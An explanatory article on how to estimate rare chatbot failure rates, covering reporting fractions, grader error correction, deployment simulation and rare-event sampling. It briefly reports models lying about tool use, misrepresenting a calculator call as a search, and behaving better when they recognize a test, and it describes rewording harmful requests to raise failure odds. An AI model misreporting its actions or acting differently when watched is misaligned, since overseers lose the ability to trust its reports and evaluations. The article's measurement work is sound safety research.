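If reviewers do find failures, they can put limits on the rate from both sides. For rare and independent failures, the chance of seeing any particular number depends only on the expected count, according to a formula called the Poisson distribution. Working backwards from it gives these ranges:

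| Failures found | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |

Take the row for three failures. If the expected count were 8.8, reviewers would find three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.6, they would find three or more only 2.5% of the time. Anything in between is reasonably compatible with finding three. (The upper end for zero failures is 3.7 instead of 3 because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top.)

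The rate is the expected count divided by the number of messages. Three failures in a random sample of a million messages mean a rate between 0.6 and 8.8 per million, so a chatbot with 2.5 billion messages a day would have between 1,500 and 22,000 failures daily. The top of that range is 14 times the bottom. That ratio would fall to about four with ten failures and to one and a half with a hundred.

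Small counts are especially misleading in before-and-after comparisons. Suppose reviewers find three failures in a million messages before an update and one in a million after it. The company could report a 67% drop in failures. But even if the update did nothing, four failures would split at least this favorably about 31% of the time.

### From known failures to all failures

The public never sees a random sample of messages. It learns of a failure only if a user notices it, tells somebody, and somebody else can confirm it. The observed count is then, on average,

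N × p × reporting fraction,

and the reporting fraction is itself a product:

share noticed × share of those reported × share of those confirmed.

If users notice one failure in ten, report one in a hundred of those, and someone confirms one in ten of the reports, the reporting fraction is one in 10,000.

Misbehavior can be hard for users to notice. Someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose, for example, usually doesn't know the right one. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, and then judge whether the chatbot had done something wrong. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's own rules for its models. Some of the misbehavior seemed imperceptible to users, and some came to light only through what the user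 did next. One person asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. Nobody could have been sure it was wrong until the user ran it, lost the data and complained.

That user complained to the chatbot but may not have told a journalist. If a failure pleases the user, as agreement with a delusion might, the user probably wouldn't notice it and a search for worsening moods probably wouldn't find it.

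People readily share funny answers, but they are presumably less eager to publish a conversation about their sex life or their suicidal thoughts. Failures are also hard to confirm, because an occasional bad answer may not recur when a reporter repeats the prompt.

Now suppose that the public knows of three confirmed cases from one year. If one failure in 10 becomes a confirmed case, the estimate is

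3 ÷ 1/10 = 30 failures.

If one in 100,000 does, it is

3 ÷ 1/100,000 = 300,000 failures.

At 2.5 billion messages a day, 30 failures in a year is a rate of one in 30 billion messages, and 300,000 is one in 3 million. These estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 because the reporting fraction is unknown. Sampling error adds far less uncertainty. Applying the interval for a count of three gives a range of 6 to 88 for the lower estimate and 62,000 to 877,000 for the higher one, a factor of 14 in each case.

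The same goes for a company that says it knows of no cases. If the reporting fraction is one in 100,000, then by the rule of three, zero known cases is compatible with up to 300,000 failures. We can infer very little about the rate from the number of known cases without some idea of the reporting fraction.

Trends in known cases have the same weakness. If a lawsuit gets people talking about a type of failure and the reporting fraction triples, the number of known cases will triple even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

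### Side effects and food poisoning

No one seems to have published a measurement of what fraction of chatbot failures get reported. Many such measurements exist for drug side effects, which doctors and other health workers report voluntarily in most countries. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had looked for side effects intensively and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects had not been reported there, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

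A reporting fraction of 6% means about 17 side effects for each report, so three reports would suggest 50 cases. With the reporting fractions from the middle half of the studies, that estimate would range from 17 to 150.

Most serious side effects went unreported too. In general practice, the unreported share was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95% even for the serious ones. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still calls underreporting a major limitation of the voluntary system, and cites an earlier review that linked it strongly to what health workers know and think about reporting.

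Chatbot users probably report less than 6% of most kinds of failure. Health workers have training and an official place to send their reports, and many chatbot users have neither. The drug studies also count only the side effects that researchers found, so more than 94% may go unreported. But posting a screenshot takes seconds, and users could report a fairly high fraction of failures as entertaining as glue on pizza.

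Food poisoning is an even closer parallel, because researchers have measured the separate steps. An American who gets sick from the bacterium Campylobacter is counted as a confirmed case only if they see a doctor and give a sample, and a laboratory tests it for Campylobacter and finds it. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) estimated how many cases are missed at each step, relying partly on a survey of the public that asked people who had recently had diarrhea whether they had sought care and submitted a sample. They estimated about 53 actual cases of Campylobacter for every confirmed one, but only 1.7 for invasive Listeria, which is so severe that nearly everyone who has it gets treatment.

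The multiplier also varies with severity within a single disease. For hospitalized Campylobacter patients, it was 1.7 instead of 53. Known cases therefore make the average case look worse than it is. Suppose the public knows of 50 severe chatbot failures and 50 mild ones, and that half of severe failures become known but only one in fifty mild ones does. There were then 100 severe failures and 2,500 mild ones, so severe failures are half of the known cases but only about 4% of the total.

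Even good measurements can leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Scallan Walter and colleagues estimate that Americans get between 700,000 and 3.8 million Campylobacter infections a year from food in the United States. They started from about 72,000 confirmed cases, and chance would change a count that size by only about 1%. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the corrections they applied to the count, including those for people who caught the infection abroad or from something other than food.

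An AI company or a regulator could survey chatbot users in a similar way, asking who had recently received a bad answer and what they did about it. The survey would measure how often users report the failures they notice, but it would miss the ones they don't.

### Fakes, duplicates and people hunting for failures

Some errors instead make failures look more common than they are. People forge screenshots, as Google complained in 2024. The same genuine screenshot may also appear in hundreds of posts. If someone collects 1,000 screenshots, 300 of them are forgeries, and each real failure appears seven times on average, the collection contains only 100 distinct failures.

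People who hunt for failures are a subtler problem, because what they find is real. They type prompts that ordinary users rarely would, and they publish nearly everything that goes wrong, so their reporting fraction is close to 1. Suppose that two of the three confirmed cases came from such hunters and one from an ordinary user. With a reporting fraction of one in 100,000 for ordinary users, the estimate is

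2 + 1 ÷ 1/100,000 = 100,002 failures

instead of 300,000. If hunters found all three, there is no ordinary case left to scale up. The estimate for ordinary users would then be zero, with an upper bound of 300,000 by the rule of three.

A critic who multiplies every known case by a large factor is therefore making a mistake, and so is a defender who doesn't multiply at all. Knowing how each case came to light helps, and news reports often include that.

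### Why graders don't remove the problem

A company has the conversations, so it can run a grader over a random sample of them instead of waiting for complaints. The grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, then takes the place of the reporting fraction. A sensitivity of 90% is much better than a reporting fraction of one in 100,000. The difficulty is the grader's specificity, which is the share of harmless messages that it correctly leaves unflagged.

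Suppose one message in 10,000 is a failure, and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity reads a million messages. There are 100 failures among them, and the grader flags

100 × 0.9 = 90 of the failures, and

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 of the harmless messages.

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, or 8%, are right. The raw flag rate is about 0.11%, 11 times the true rate of 0.01%. The grader wrongly flags only one harmless message in a thousand, but harmless messages outnumber failures by 9,999 to one.

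The next table keeps everything the same except the specificity:

| Specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Flag rate divided by true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 101 |
| 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 99.999% | 90 | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |

In the last row the flag rate is correct only because ten false flags happen to replace ten failures that the grader missed.

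In a footnote to its October 2025 figures on mental-health emergencies, OpenAI acknowledged that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. One in 10,000 is also the share of messages in which OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company cautioned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can significantly change the reported numbers. It did not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't tell how much false alarms might have raised the figures.

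Reviewers could weed out the false flags by reading all 1,090 flagged messages, which would take a few days and leave the 90 real failures. They would still not find the failures the grader missed, which are scattered among nearly 999,000 unflagged messages. If they read 3,000 of those and found no failures, the rate among unflagged messages could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in a thousand, or about 1,000 missed failures.

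An automated grader can miss many defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated check failed none of 100 simulated conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as trouble with the step where a customer confirms an order. By the rule of three, the check's sensitivity is at most about 13%, with 95% confidence.

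The language model that graded a larger set of 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. But its scoring sheet covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so it filed nearly all the notes about carts and confirmations under tone of voice. The pass-or-fail check didn't use these scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't answer, or broke one of a few fixed rules, so the 0% failure rate didn't measure how well the chatbot took orders.

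### Correcting the flag rate

If a company knows its grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the flag rate to the true rate. Flags come from real failures and from harmless messages, so

flag rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named for the two researchers who published it for medical tests in 1978:

p = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

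In the example, the flag rate is 0.0010899, so

p = (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.0001,

which is the correct one in 10,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for AI graders. They also work out in which direction an uncorrected rate is wrong. For the grader in this example, the raw flag rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 1%, and too low above that. Nearly all the failures that companies call rare are well below 1%.

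The trouble is that the correction subtracts one small number from another of almost the same size. A tiny error in the assumed specificity therefore has a huge effect on the result. The true rate in each row below is 1 in 10,000, and the true specificity is 99.9%:

| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.89% | −0.1 |
| 99.90% | 1.0 |
| 99.91% | 2.1 |
| 99.95% | 6.6 |

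An error of a hundredth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative, which is impossible for a rate. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise it only from 1.0 to 1.1.

People would have to label about 380,000 harmless messages by hand to know the grader's specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point. With that much labeling, the company would hardly need the grader, because a random sample of that size would contain about 38 real failures, and counting them would already put the rate between 0.7 and 1.4 per 10,000. Running the grader on more traffic doesn't help. Lee and colleagues point out that once the graded sample is very large, the remaining uncertainty depends only on how many messages people have labeled.

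Published studies work with far fewer labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar comments. The grader was right on 91 of the 94 pairs labeled dissimilar, a specificity of 96.8%. With that grader, the correction turns any flag rate below 3.2% into zero. This did no harm there because the study measured common events, but it would reduce every chatbot failure rate discussed so far to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether titles that language models recommended were in a catalog. For one movie catalog, the specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

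Epidemiologists argued publicly about the same problem in 2020. A Stanford team tested about 3,300 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 1.5%, or about 50 people, tested positive. The test had given false positives for 3 of 371 samples known to be negative. That suggests a false-positive rate of 0.8%, but so few samples can't rule out 1.9%. At that rate, 3,330 people without antibodies would produce about 63 positives, so all of the survey's positives could have been false. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) calculated the interval for the share of infected people by several methods, and all but one of the intervals included zero.

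The team then gathered more data on the test, bringing the total to 3,324 known negatives, and estimated that between 0.7% and 1.8% of people had antibodies. That range was probably still too narrow, and *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate* (2020) widened it to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mainly by allowing the test's accuracy to vary between laboratories. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) recommends this kind of analysis for rare diseases in general. The antibodies in Santa Clara were about a hundred times as common as a failure that occurs in one message out of 10,000.

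Even without correction, a raw flag rate sets an upper limit on the false-positive rate. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, a study of mass testing in Slovakia, made the worst-case assumption that every positive result was false. Under that assumption, the false-positive rate can't be higher than the share of people who tested positive, which was very low in counties with little disease. Similarly, a grader that flags 0.11% of messages has a false-positive rate of at most 0.11%. The true failure rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by the sensitivity, so here it is at most 0.12%.

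A company with a very low flag rate can fairly claim that its failure rate is "less than" some figure if it knows its grader's sensitivity. If Google's one in 7 million was a flag rate, false flags could only have inflated it. The question for Google would be how many violations its system missed.

### Clusters

The rule of three and the Poisson intervals both assume that failures are independent. Failures in real traffic come in clusters, which makes a sample worth less than its size suggests. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

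n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of messages per conversation and ρ measures how alike the messages in a conversation are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Take 100,000 clean messages from 10,000 conversations of ten messages each. With ρ = 0.5, they are worth about 18,000 independent messages, and the upper bound rises from one in 33,000 to about one in 6,000. With ρ = 1, every conversation is either entirely good or entirely bad, so the sample is worth only 10,000.

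Repeating the same prompts many times gives little evidence about how often a model fails on other prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gave each model 90 prompts and collected 9,000 responses, about 100 per prompt. If a model never failed, the rule of three would put its failure rate on those 90 prompts below one in 3,000. But because the test used only 90 prompts, that result could rule out little about prompts in general, except that more than about one in 30 reliably causes failures.

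Researchers can partly avoid the problem by choosing one response per conversation, as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat. When they can't, they can still account for it when calculating uncertainty. In the study of AI reviewers, researchers compared 65,704 pairs of comments from only 82 papers. They estimated how much their results might vary by chance by repeatedly drawing new samples of whole papers instead of single pairs.

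Clustering also affects the few publicly known cases. If all three confirmed failures come from one user's long conversation, they count as one event. The interval for the expected number of such conversations is then 0.03 to 5.6, before adjusting for unreported ones.

### Rates that change

The formulas also assume one fixed rate, and chatbots change every few months. Williams and colleagues measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT traffic across four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Some of the results, in failures per 100,000 responses, were:

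| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Support for extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful content more than tripled from one model to the next, fell by half, and then doubled. The rate of extremism rose even more steeply at first, but the samples for the early models were around 200,000 conversations, so the lowest rates may be based on very few responses. The newer models were not worse in every category, since help with violent crime became less common overall.

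Rates also changed while the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next. They warn that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Users change too, such as when students return from vacation or a news story prompts people to try a particular question.

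A good record goes out of date when the model changes. Suppose a company has checked nine million messages without finding a failure, but eight million of them came from an older model. The upper bound on the current model's failure rate is then 3 in one million, not 3 in nine million, unless the company has reason to think the two models behave alike.

A grader's accuracy can depend on which model it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same grader mark biology answers from two language models. He measured the grader's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Fiedler also found that researchers who correct both models' results using a grader's accuracy on just one of them can conclude with high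 confidence that the worse model is better.

When failures are rare, much less than that can produce a false trend. Suppose the true rate stays at one in 10,000, but the new model writes in a plainer style, so the grader wrongly flags one harmless message in 2,000 instead of one in 1,000. Flags per million messages fall from 1,090 to 590. Failures would appear to fall by 46% even though the true rate hadn't changed, and the company would need people to label a fresh set of the new model's responses to find that out.

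## How can a rate too low to show up in testing be estimated?

Before release, a company has only tests of its new model, with no production traffic to sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical test size at hundreds to thousands of prompts. By the rule of three, 1,000 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 7.5 million failures a day at 2.5 billion daily messages. To put an upper bound of one in a million on the rate, the company would need about three million replies without a failure, the same number as with production traffic.

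*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. If human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a test fleet has to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse.

Measuring a low rate takes even more testing than bounding it. When failures are rare and independent, a sample expected to contain c failures will typically be off by about √c, a relative error of 1/√c. To get within about 10%, testers need to see around 100 failures, which takes 100/p replies for a rate p. That means 100 million replies for a rate of one in a million, and 100 billion, or 40 days of ChatGPT's traffic, for a rate of one in a billion. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also gives the 100 billion figure.

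Nearly all of those replies would be harmless, so researchers look for ways to spend less effort on them. Jones and colleagues use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given prompt produces the failure. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across all the prompts people send.

### Replaying real conversations

The surest way to get a realistic mix of prompts is to take them from real users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this, and Williams and colleagues give the details:

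1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet.
4. Fix the graders' instructions and have them measure the share of replies in each category of misbehavior. That share is the forecast.
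5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations to test forecasts for its 20 categories of misbehavior. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies, were:

| | Previous model's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
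|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was the least accurate, about 21 times too low. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the forecast rate would mean 42,500 cases and the actual rate 880,000.

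Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. To separate the causes, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. Those prompts came from the right users at the right time, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspected the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed it.

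A company could make a forecast with much less work by assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company most needs to know about the categories where the rate changes this much, but it can't identify them with certainty before release.

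The simulation was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got 7 right.

OpenAI registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts in the table on April 20, 2026, after the model's release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It had registered a first set on March 6, before the release, and then improved the simulation.

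Replaying conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic, and nearly all of the material from traditional tests as tests. A low failure rate in the simulation is therefore less likely to result from the model recognizing the test.

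OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure just below that limit could still happen about 12,500 times a day. OpenAI also warns that a run of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. With one simulated reply per conversation, the run would have about a 10% chance of catching such a failure even once, yet the failure could occur 250 times a day.

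Williams and colleagues also excluded ChatGPT business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models from the sample. People may well prefer temporary chats for sensitive subjects, which could make some failures more common in those chats.

Each simulation covers only one reply. The old model wrote all the earlier replies in the conversation, so the simulation can't show the new model leading a user astray over fifty messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their forecasts didn't meaningfully improve.

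Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, are harder to replay. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools when they replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. Its error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, once the model imitating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

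### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Deployment simulation can measure a failure only if it appears in the sample. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast failures that had not appeared. Two prompts may both produce only good replies in a test, even if their elicitation probabilities (the chance that each produces a bad reply) are one in a billion and one in 1,000. If developers can measure that difference, they can see how the risk rises toward the worst prompts and estimate how much worse the worst prompts in a larger set would be.

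The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Turn it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to much smaller shares, such as the top prompt in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, is the reason to expect a straight line. The highest values in large samples from many distributions tend toward one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, for which the top of the plot is approximately straight.

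Suppose a test finds that the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on the plot means that it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | Expected elicitation probability of the riskiest |
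|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure, but the line predicts that a set of 100,000 prompts would contain one that fails about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on prompts that a language model had written to seek dangerous chemical and biological information. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value for the riskiest prompt, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. That margin is wide, since with a forecast of one in 1,000, the true value could be anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

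Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The riskiest prompt's elicitation probability differs from the product's failure rate. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one prompt in a large set would produce the failure. These forecasts, made from 1,000 test prompts, were typically off by a factor of about 20.

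In most of these experiments, the researchers chose one particular bad answer in advance and calculated how likely the model was to give it. This requires only one pass through the model, but it misses every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled hundreds of replies to some prompts and checked them for a telltale keyword. The points often fell close to a straight line there too, with some noise.

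The largest set of distinct prompts had 100,000, which ChatGPT handles in about three and a half seconds. To forecast a whole day from 1,000 prompts, a developer would have to extend the line by a factor of 2.5 million, while most of the tests extended it by a factor of 1,000 or less. Because the line is based on only ten points, one unusual prompt in the test set can change its slope.

Jones and colleagues also used older models, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 from 2024, and newer models' riskiest prompts may not follow the same line. Their method assumes that later prompts come from the same mix as the test prompts. People trying to break a chatbot are likely to violate this assumption, because they change their approach when it fails.

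### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Angell and colleagues wanted to measure elicitation probabilities from real replies with a reasonable amount of computation. They first showed how much can be missed by checking one reply per request, using 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test and five small models that anyone can download. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly drawn replies to each, 74.0% produced at least one.

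The extra sampling also changed how the models compared. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%. The share for Olmo-3-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Every prompt in the test asked for something harmful, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use. A prompt also counts toward the 74.0% even if only one of its 10,000 replies was bad. With that many replies, if the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, about 63% of prompts that got only harmless replies would still have at least one flag. But the same grader flagged any replies on only 17.9% of the prompts for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 74.0%.

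Drawing 10,000 replies to each of 313 prompts takes more than three million replies per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They make an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and then correct for the alteration. For k sampled replies x₁ to x_k, the estimated elicitation probability is

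(1/k) × the sum over all k replies of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the grader calls the reply a failure and 0 if not. The original model writes exactly that reply with probability p(xᵢ), and the altered model writes it with probability q(xᵢ). If the altered model writes some bad reply 1,000 times as often as the original, each appearance in the sample counts as a thousandth of a failure. The smaller weight cancels out the extra appearances, so the estimate is right on average.

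Take a prompt with only two possible bad replies, A and B. The original model gives A twice in 100,000 tries and B eight times, so the elicitation probability is 10 in 100,000, or 0.0001. The altered model gives A 10% of the time and B 40%. The weights are then

0.00002 / 0.1 = 0.0002 for each A, and

0.00008 / 0.4 = 0.0002 for each B.

A sample of 1,000 replies from the altered model will contain about 100 A's and 400 B's, so the estimate is

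(100 × 0.0002 + 400 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is correct. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would contain no failures at all about 90% of the time.

A badly chosen altered model can be much worse than none. Suppose it gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 replies. Each A counts for 0.00004 and each B for 8. In 99% of samples of 1,000 replies, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the other 1%, a single B adds 8/1,000 = 0.008, and the estimate is about 80 times too high. The average over many samples is still right, but a company that takes one sample will probably conclude that its model is five times safer than it is.

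Yang and colleagues point out that the problem is hard to detect from such a sample. The 500 A's all have similar weights, so the estimate looks stable, but the sample is missing the replies that would reveal the problem. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the altered model with the original one and by switching back to the original partway through a reply.

In tests, importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. For example, it could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The comparison is less certain at low rates, because the plain-sampling estimate was based on 10,000 replies. At a rate of one in 10,000, those replies would contain only one failure on average, which makes that estimate very imprecise.

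The method that needed less compute let them test many more prompts. They had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning, and found that rewording could shift the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest rewording.

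A test with only one wording can therefore be badly wrong about users, who will phrase the same question in many ways. If people chose evenly among 26 wordings, and 25 of them failed once in a million times while the last failed 19% of the time, the average would be

0.19 / 26 ≈ 0.0073,

or about one in 140. A tester who tried only one of the safer wordings would put the risk some 7,000 times too low.

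Angell and colleagues also combined their estimates with extreme value theory. They measured the elicitation probabilities of 30% of the reworded prompts and used these to predict the chance that a given number of the remaining prompts would include one above a chosen risk level. The predictions were accurate, but both groups contained rewordings of the same requests, which made the task easier than predicting what new users will ask.

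### Later estimators

Several groups published related methods in 2026, and their results show how hard it is to check an estimate of a very rare event.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow a technique from physics. They cut off a finished text at some point, have the model write a new ending, and use a rule that favors unusual texts to decide whether to keep the new version. After many rounds, most of the texts are unusual, and the researchers reweight them to estimate how often the model would produce such texts by itself. They demonstrated this by estimating how often a tiny model that writes children's stories produces one that is very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried the technique on events they could check, and it worked for moderately rare ones but found no cases of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

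Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the original model rather than an altered one. They have it write many replies at once and pause it at regular intervals to check which ones seem to be heading toward a failure. Suppose there are 100 half-written replies, each with a weight of 1/100, and two look likely to fail. The method might replace those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 2/100, and reduce the other 98 to 50 that share the remaining 98/100. The model then continues all 100. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished replies that are failures.

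Liu and colleagues also tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 replies per run. The earlier method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% for three kinds of harmful request, while the new method's were off by 14%, 16% and 26%. But the failures weren't very rare, occurring at rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. By the square-root rule, plain sampling with the same total number of replies over the five runs would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%. So the test shows little about whether either method is worth using for common failures, and even less about rare ones.

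A test on a small story-writing model came closer to the real problem. The failure was a toxic story, which one prompt produced about once in 80,000 tries. The best version of the new method needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. That reduction is useful, but too small to make a rate of one in a billion practical to estimate.

The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changes, as it often does when a company revises its content rules. Liu and colleagues collected samples under a strict definition of toxicity and reused them to estimate the rate under a looser one. Angell and colleagues' method gave an estimate that was 58% too low, because its altered model had concentrated on stories that were toxic by the strict definition. The new method's estimates were within about 14%, because all its text came from the original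 model.

Yang and colleagues have checked rates as low as one in a billion, the lowest anyone has checked. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original, and used that copy for importance sampling. For events rarer than one in ten million, this reduced the computation needed by a factor of more than 800 on average, even counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 15 of the true rate.

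They could check such low rates because most of the events were very simple, such as a particular word appearing in a short text. Adding up the probabilities that the model gives this word at each step yields an accurate rate even if the word never appears. No such shortcut exists for a failure that a grader has to recognize, such as dangerous medical advice. The savings in computation also shrank for more complicated events. For texts that had to contain three particular words in any order, computation fell by at most a factor of 11. Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

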